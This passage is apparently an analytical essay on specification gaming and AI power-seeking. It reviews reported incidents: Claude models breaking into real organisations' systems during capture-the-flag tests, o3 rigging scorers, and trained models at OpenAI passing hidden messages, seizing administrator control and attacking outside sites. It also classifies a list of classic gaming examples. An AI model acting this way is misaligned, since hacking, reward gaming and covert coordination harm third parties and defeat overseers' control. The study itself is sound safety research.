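It isn't certain that ROME was the model involved. The team describes the incident in a section about preparing training data, and says the problem arose while agents were doing tasks to produce examples. According to the paper, stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude and a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced many of the examples that ROME learned from. But the team also refers to records from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model was in training. Live Science reports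 that the behaviour did not appear during training, but the alerts came from the training servers.

After the story reached the press in March 2026, a post on X that readers took to be Alibaba's response said that a model had been given the task of investigating unusually high processor use on a server. According to the post, the model simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find. If this is what happened, the simulation was meant to fit the task, not to gain money or computing power. The post and the paper may concern different incidents, because the post described a single event that monitoring caught at once and that affected nothing outside the sandbox, while the paper describes repeated violations that puzzled the team at first. Axios asked the researchers and Alibaba for comment but got no immediate response.

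The ROME case is therefore probably real misbehaviour by some agent, and it would be an important example if the team published the logs. For now, the evidence is strong about what the agent took but weak about why. In the o1 case, by contrast, the purpose was obvious but the gain was modest.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

The purpose is also fairly clear in a more serious set of incidents from 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, it added a fourth incident and a much more detailed analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

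All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
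- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 comes closest to textbook instrumental behaviour. It needed an account to upload its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to register the email address. It tried to pay for a number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service and carried on.

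Two of these agents tried to get cryptocurrency, but with Mythos 5 we can see why. It was trying to fund one purchase and stopped looking for money when it found a free alternative. An agent saving funds for later would have had a reason to keep looking.

The models gained real access that was useful beyond the task. Resetting the exercise wouldn't restore the company's deleted records or undo the installation of a malicious package. But the models had no apparent plan to use the access for anything else. Anthropic found that they kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, except where they tried to stop altogether. It found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal what they had done. The lack of concealment fits the idea that they were only pursuing the flag, since an agent trying to keep its access would have a reason to hide it.

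### Did the models think it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic now identifies two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

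The evidence for biased reasoning comes partly from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

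Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

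Recklessness makes an agent more likely to take whatever its task seems to need, but it isn't a desire for power. A reckless agent with an easy task might never gain anything. These models had a hard task, a connection that nobody had meant to give them, and instructions to break into a computer. The instructions make the incidents weaker evidence for a general tendency, because the designers were testing the models' skill at gaining access, though they hadn't wanted them to access strangers' systems.

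In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. It's hard to know what they would do in a real system that looked like a test.

Anthropic was judging its own models, although it has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a similar case, separate from the four incidents, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, so the access didn't result from a misconfiguration.

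### Cheating that leaves the agent with nothing

Most reported gaming by language-model agents is much less dramatic. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that altered tests or scoring code, or found the answers used to check their work. For example, when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, it wrote one that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

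METR found such behaviour in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

An agent that rewrites its scorer usually rigs one result and gains no better tools or wider access, like the GenProg program that deleted its answer files. METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign because it was easy to detect and the model openly described what it was doing.

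Unlike GenProg, o3 could often tell that it was cheating. After o3 had planned the timing trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played.

Telling the model not to cheat did little to stop it. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and, according to figures that Rogero reproduces, in 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, that is a difference of three runs, so the instruction may not have made cheating more likely. METR points out that the model gets no reward for its score in these evaluations. The cheating is probably a habit from training, where similar tricks did earn reward.

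A habit of cheating could lead agents to gain resources or control in settings where cheating requires more access. In the o1 exercise, for example, the model used control of the host computer as a shortcut to the flag. The agents in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, though, already had access to most of what they needed to cheat, so they had no reason to gain more.

METR has since collected more serious cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scored each for deception and for "overreach", which includes acquiring or using resources the agent wasn't meant to have, and 25 involved both. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour but chose some incidents because they were interesting, so the proportions don't show how common each kind is.

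METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It thought agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to keep a large one hidden from an active investigation.

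Anthropic disclosed the break-ins after METR reached this conclusion, but they are consistent with it, because the models took extreme actions to complete an exercise and apparently pursued no other goal. The ROME mining might not be consistent with it. METR's 44 incidents don't seem to include the mining, since all the public reports METR used came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

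## How the whole list divides, and why

Applying the five questions to every entry on Krakovna's list gives a rough idea of how many of the classic examples involve power. The April 2024 copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. The counts below leave out the nine entries that appear only in the GitHub copy.

The strict count includes an entry only if the evidence points to a gain in power on all five questions. The system must have gained something besides score, been able to keep using it, and gained it as a means to its objective. The gain must also be useful for other goals, and the behaviour must be gaming. The generous count includes any entry that a reasonable reader could take as a gain, however small or poorly documented. Each entry goes into only one group.

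| Group | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 55 | 26 |
| A resource or capability gained | 1 | 11 |
| An opponent, test or judge affected | 4 | 15 |
| An unplanned source of information | 1 | 4 |
| Staying in play | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 62 | 62 |

The strict count finds a gain in 7 entries (11 percent) and the generous count in 36 (58 percent). Under their titles on the list, they are:

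- Resource or capability: "Walking up walls" in the strict count. The generous count adds "Gripper", "Indolent Cannibals", "Montezuma's Revenge - key", "Sonic", "Superweapons" and five of the "Evolved creatures" entries (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, suffocation and twitching).
- Opponent, test or judge: "Eurisko - authorship", "Hide-and-seek", "Tic-tac-toe memory bomb" and "World Models" in the strict count. The generous count adds "Football", "Goal classifiers", "Player Disappearance", "Program repair - files", "Robot hand", "Strategy game beta testing", "Wall Sensor Stack" and the four "Reward modeling" entries.
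- Information: "Oscillator" in the strict count. The generous count adds "CycleGAN steganography", "Data order - mushrooms" and "Timing attack".
- Staying in play: "Playing dumb" in the strict count. The generous count adds "Boat race", "Eurisko - fleet", "Go pass", "Road Runner" and "Tetris pass".

Six of the extra entries follow from one decision, which is to count the robot hand as affecting its judge because it appeared to grasp an object. By the same reasoning, the list includes a robot arm that fooled an image classifier by moving in a peculiar way, agents that exploited faults in a learned reward model in four video games, and an agent that kept a wall sensor active by pressing a block against it at just the right spot. None of these systems could do anything new afterwards. If a lasting effect is required, these six and the robot hand all drop out, which brings the generous count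 down to 29.

Some of the other extra entries fail only one question. "Player Disappearance" lacks good evidence that PlayFun removed the hockey player because it helped. In "Football", the player is supposed to beat the goalkeeper one-on-one but kicks the ball out of bounds, so the goalkeeper has to leave the goal to throw it in. The player gets a clear shot but has to give the other side the ball, which trades one advantage for another. In "Sonic", an agent slips through the walls of a level, much as the NERO robots climbed over theirs, but the entry doesn't show whether this worked in more than one place.

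"Qbert - cliff" stays in the score-only group despite its description, because the agent almost certainly never gained a life.

### The borderline entries

"World Models" is the hardest to classify. As Dharna and colleagues explain, Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict what happens in the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions. The agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

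Inside the predicted game, the agent gains control over its opponents, which would help with almost any goal that requires staying alive. But Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy works by visiting situations the networks predict badly, and that it would fail in the real game. One could therefore describe the agent either as disarming its enemies or as finding errors in the networks' predictions. The strict count includes this example because the hiders who pushed ramps through walls also relied on a flaw in a simulated world, and counting only one of the two would be inconsistent.

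The strict count leaves out CycleGAN, although the system did hide information. It translates aerial photographs into street maps and back again, and training rewards it when the final photograph matches the original. A map has too little detail for this, so the system hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the same spot on the map looked plain grey. A hidden channel could be useful for other purposes, but CycleGAN used it only to preserve information that it already had and that its objective required it to preserve.

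The only source for "Timing attack" is a 2013 Hacker News comment describing an evolved image classifier that worked out labels from where the images sat on a hard drive. This could work if images with the same label were stored together and took a similar time to read. In "Data order - mushrooms", neural networks learned that edible and poisonous mushrooms came up alternately, and ignored what the mushrooms looked like. Both systems got information that nobody had meant to give them, but they could use it only to answer one test, and shuffling the files or the mushrooms would have made it useless.

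The circuit that became a radio did better because it picked up something from outside its task, but it is still the weakest of the seven strict cases. Dharna and colleagues report that its output fluctuated rapidly in frequency and was just stable enough during a 2-millisecond test to score well. It would have made a poor clock, though a circuit that can pick up radio signals might be useful for other things.

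In "Long legs", a reinforcement-learning agent that could redesign its own body gave itself extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward. This is the same trick that Sims's falling towers used, although it involves self-modification, which people worry about in advanced AI. Falling over uses up the creature's advantage, unlike twitching, which gives a swimmer extra speed for as long as it continues. Counting long legs as a useful capability anyway would mean also counting the falling towers and Krčah's pole-shaped creatures, which would bring the generous count to 39.

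"Superweapons" has the opposite problem, with a large gain but no sign of specification gaming. In 2016 the gaming site Kotaku reported that computer-controlled characters in Elite Dangerous, an online space game, had created overpowered weapons and started hunting players. The entry quotes an explanation that "some form of networking issue" let the characters merge the properties of different weapons. Nothing there suggests that training or selection favoured the weapons, so the case shows very little about optimisation.

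### When does gaming bring a gain in power?

Three conditions seem likely to affect whether a system gains resources, options or control: there is something it can hold, it can act on an opponent or evaluator, and it has enough time to benefit from an investment. Comparing cases gives some support to each, but there are also counterexamples.

Faulty energy accounting gave Yaeger's cannibals a resource but gave Sims's swimmers only faster movement, because the swimmers couldn't store what they gained.

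But an agent can game its reward without gaining resources, even in a world full of useful things. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing and then through reinforcement learning. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory, it could make the item appear without crafting it. The agent got the reward for obtaining the item but couldn't use it. Without a real crafting table, it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe, so it ended up with fewer resources than if it had played as intended.

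This didn't happen when the researchers started from a version of the agent trained on the first few minutes of human games. They think this version was already better at gathering materials and making basic tools. Real tools lead to further rewards and phantom ones don't, so an agent that can reach those rewards has a reason to make real tools. If the researchers are right, a resource is worth gathering only if the agent can reach the later reward.

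It also needs enough time. Suppose an investment takes k steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and then raises its reward per step by a fraction g. In an episode of T steps, this pays off if

(1 + g)(T − k) > T

which means that T has to be greater than k(1 + 1/g). An investment that takes 10 steps and adds 20 percent is therefore worthwhile only in episodes longer than 60 steps. Heavy discounting has a similar effect. With a discount rate of 0.95, the same investment would be a mistake even in an endless game, but with the 0.998 used in hide-and-seek it would easily pay off.

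Not every gain takes time, though. The tic-tac-toe network could crash an opponent with its opening move.

Reach is easiest to see in systems that write programs. Dharna and colleagues point out that a program can interact with the computer that evaluates it, so it has more to exploit than the task itself. In the ACES project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model.

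The AI Scientist could likewise change its time limit. A figure in Dharna and colleagues' account shows it raising the limit from two hours to four, a fairly modest amount of extra computing time.

A system can gain a capability with no opponent or evaluator in reach, as the wall-climbing robots did, so having one in reach matters mainly for gaining control over others. A system also sometimes does better by giving up control. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their own troops. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them, which increased their reward. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that gaming an objective tends to bring control.

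I think the best explanation for all this is cost.

How hard it is to gain a resource or a form of control explains these cases better than any of the three conditions alone. Optimisation favours gaining one when that is the easiest way the system can find to raise its score. The hide-and-seek agents fenced off a small area of food but ignored a slightly larger one, although they had boxes, opponents and time in both cases.

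Recent language-model agents fit this too. Rogero describes how they often escalate when someone blocks an easy way to cheat. If they can't find leaked answers on the web, they look for a test's source code on GitHub, and if they can't use GitHub, they look for workarounds or copies elsewhere.

The most extreme case that Rogero reports happened at OpenAI in 2026. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks.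 They were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. They could keep using the access they gained, the evaluators' systems were within reach, and they had months to act. The list of classic examples ends in 2021 and includes no similar case.

### What the counts can support

The percentages describe the list and not specification gaming in general, because the entries aren't a systematic sample. Uneven reporting could make the share of power gains on the list much higher or lower than the true share. Suppose there have been 1,100 cases of gaming, of which 100 (9 percent) involved a gain in power and 1,000 were score-only, and that people report 5 percent of the score-only cases. If they report 20 percent of the gains, the list will have 50 score-only entries and 20 gains, a share of 29 percent. If they report only 1 percent of the gains, the share will be 2 percent.

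The entries also aren't independent. Three come from Murphy's PlayFun and three from Sims's creatures, while all four hide-and-seek exploits share one entry. Splitting that entry would add at least one more gain to the strict count, because surfing on a box gives a seeker new options.

Dharna and colleagues' collection of 26 anecdotes avoids one problem by mostly leaving out tests designed to see whether an AI system would manipulate or coerce people. The behaviour it describes generally appeared while researchers were working on something else. But Dharna and colleagues, too, chose their cases for being surprising.

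One behaviour can also fit two descriptions. The organisms that played dead in Avida stayed in the population, but they also gained processor time, so they could just as reasonably go in the resource group. Dharna and colleagues face the same problem when they separate faulty rewards from faulty environments. They class the StarCraft troops' escape as a fault in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the game's boundary. They note that if the researchers had added a penalty instead, the escape would have counted as a fault in the reward.

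The 55 score-only entries are also weak evidence of what the same systems would have done with more to gain, because most come from short games or simulations that offered few resources. On the strict count, at least seven entries, covering several methods, show optimisation favouring gains in power that nobody directly rewarded or wanted. All seven happened in simulations, games or laboratories. This fits *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which found a strong conceptual case that some AI systems will seek power but no convincing real-world examples at that time.

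### Carlsmith's general dynamic and Thorstad's objection

A list made up mostly of score-only exploits is consistent with Carlsmith's argument. He cites the circling boat and the robot hand only to show that systems exploit imperfect objectives, and relies on hide-and-seek for the point about resources. He thinks the dynamic in that case, where agents take control of whatever helps them reach their objective, will carry over to more advanced systems. Money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence are useful for a very wide range of objectives, so such an agent would have far more reasons to seek control in the real world than the hide-and-seek agents had in a room with two ramps.

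On this view, the Lego arm gained nothing because its environment contained nothing worth gaining. The seven strict cases are more informative, because evolution, reinforcement learning and Eurisko's rule-writing all found something useful to take or control when it was available.

Thorstad can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion that people often draw from it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest of the three claims he separates, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A hundred more cases like the missing ramps wouldn't establish that claim. They would show that agents take useful things when doing so takes little sacrifice, as do people who never seek that kind of power.

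Thorstad also uses a thought experiment to challenge the theorems meant to close this gap. In Turner and colleagues' model, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because a system that is off can reach only one state. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. By the POWER formula, an agent that could settle in any of 99 such states would have a POWER of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the seeker who can reach three rooms. Most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland.

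If real agents would behave like this, we could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because all the sheep-counting states are equally pointless to them, then we can't predict how they would treat shutdown from the number of states either.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes, but training doesn't. His example is that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit don't make it more likely that he would have turned out to be a criminal. CoastRunners and Montezuma's Revenge support his point, because the actual reward explained what the agents did.

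His argument about language models is less convincing. He suggests that they are much less likely than simple systems to exploit a badly stated goal, because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But METR found that o3 would cheat even though it could recognise that its plan went against the user's intention. Carlsmith had already argued that getting a system to pursue the right objectives is harder than getting it to understand them.

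The recent incidents narrow the gap between taking something useful and disempowering humanity. Breaking into other companies' systems to do better on a test is uncomfortably close to the bank robbery that Thorstad says he wouldn't commit. It is still far from seeking permanent control over humanity, and the models apparently broke in only to pass the test.
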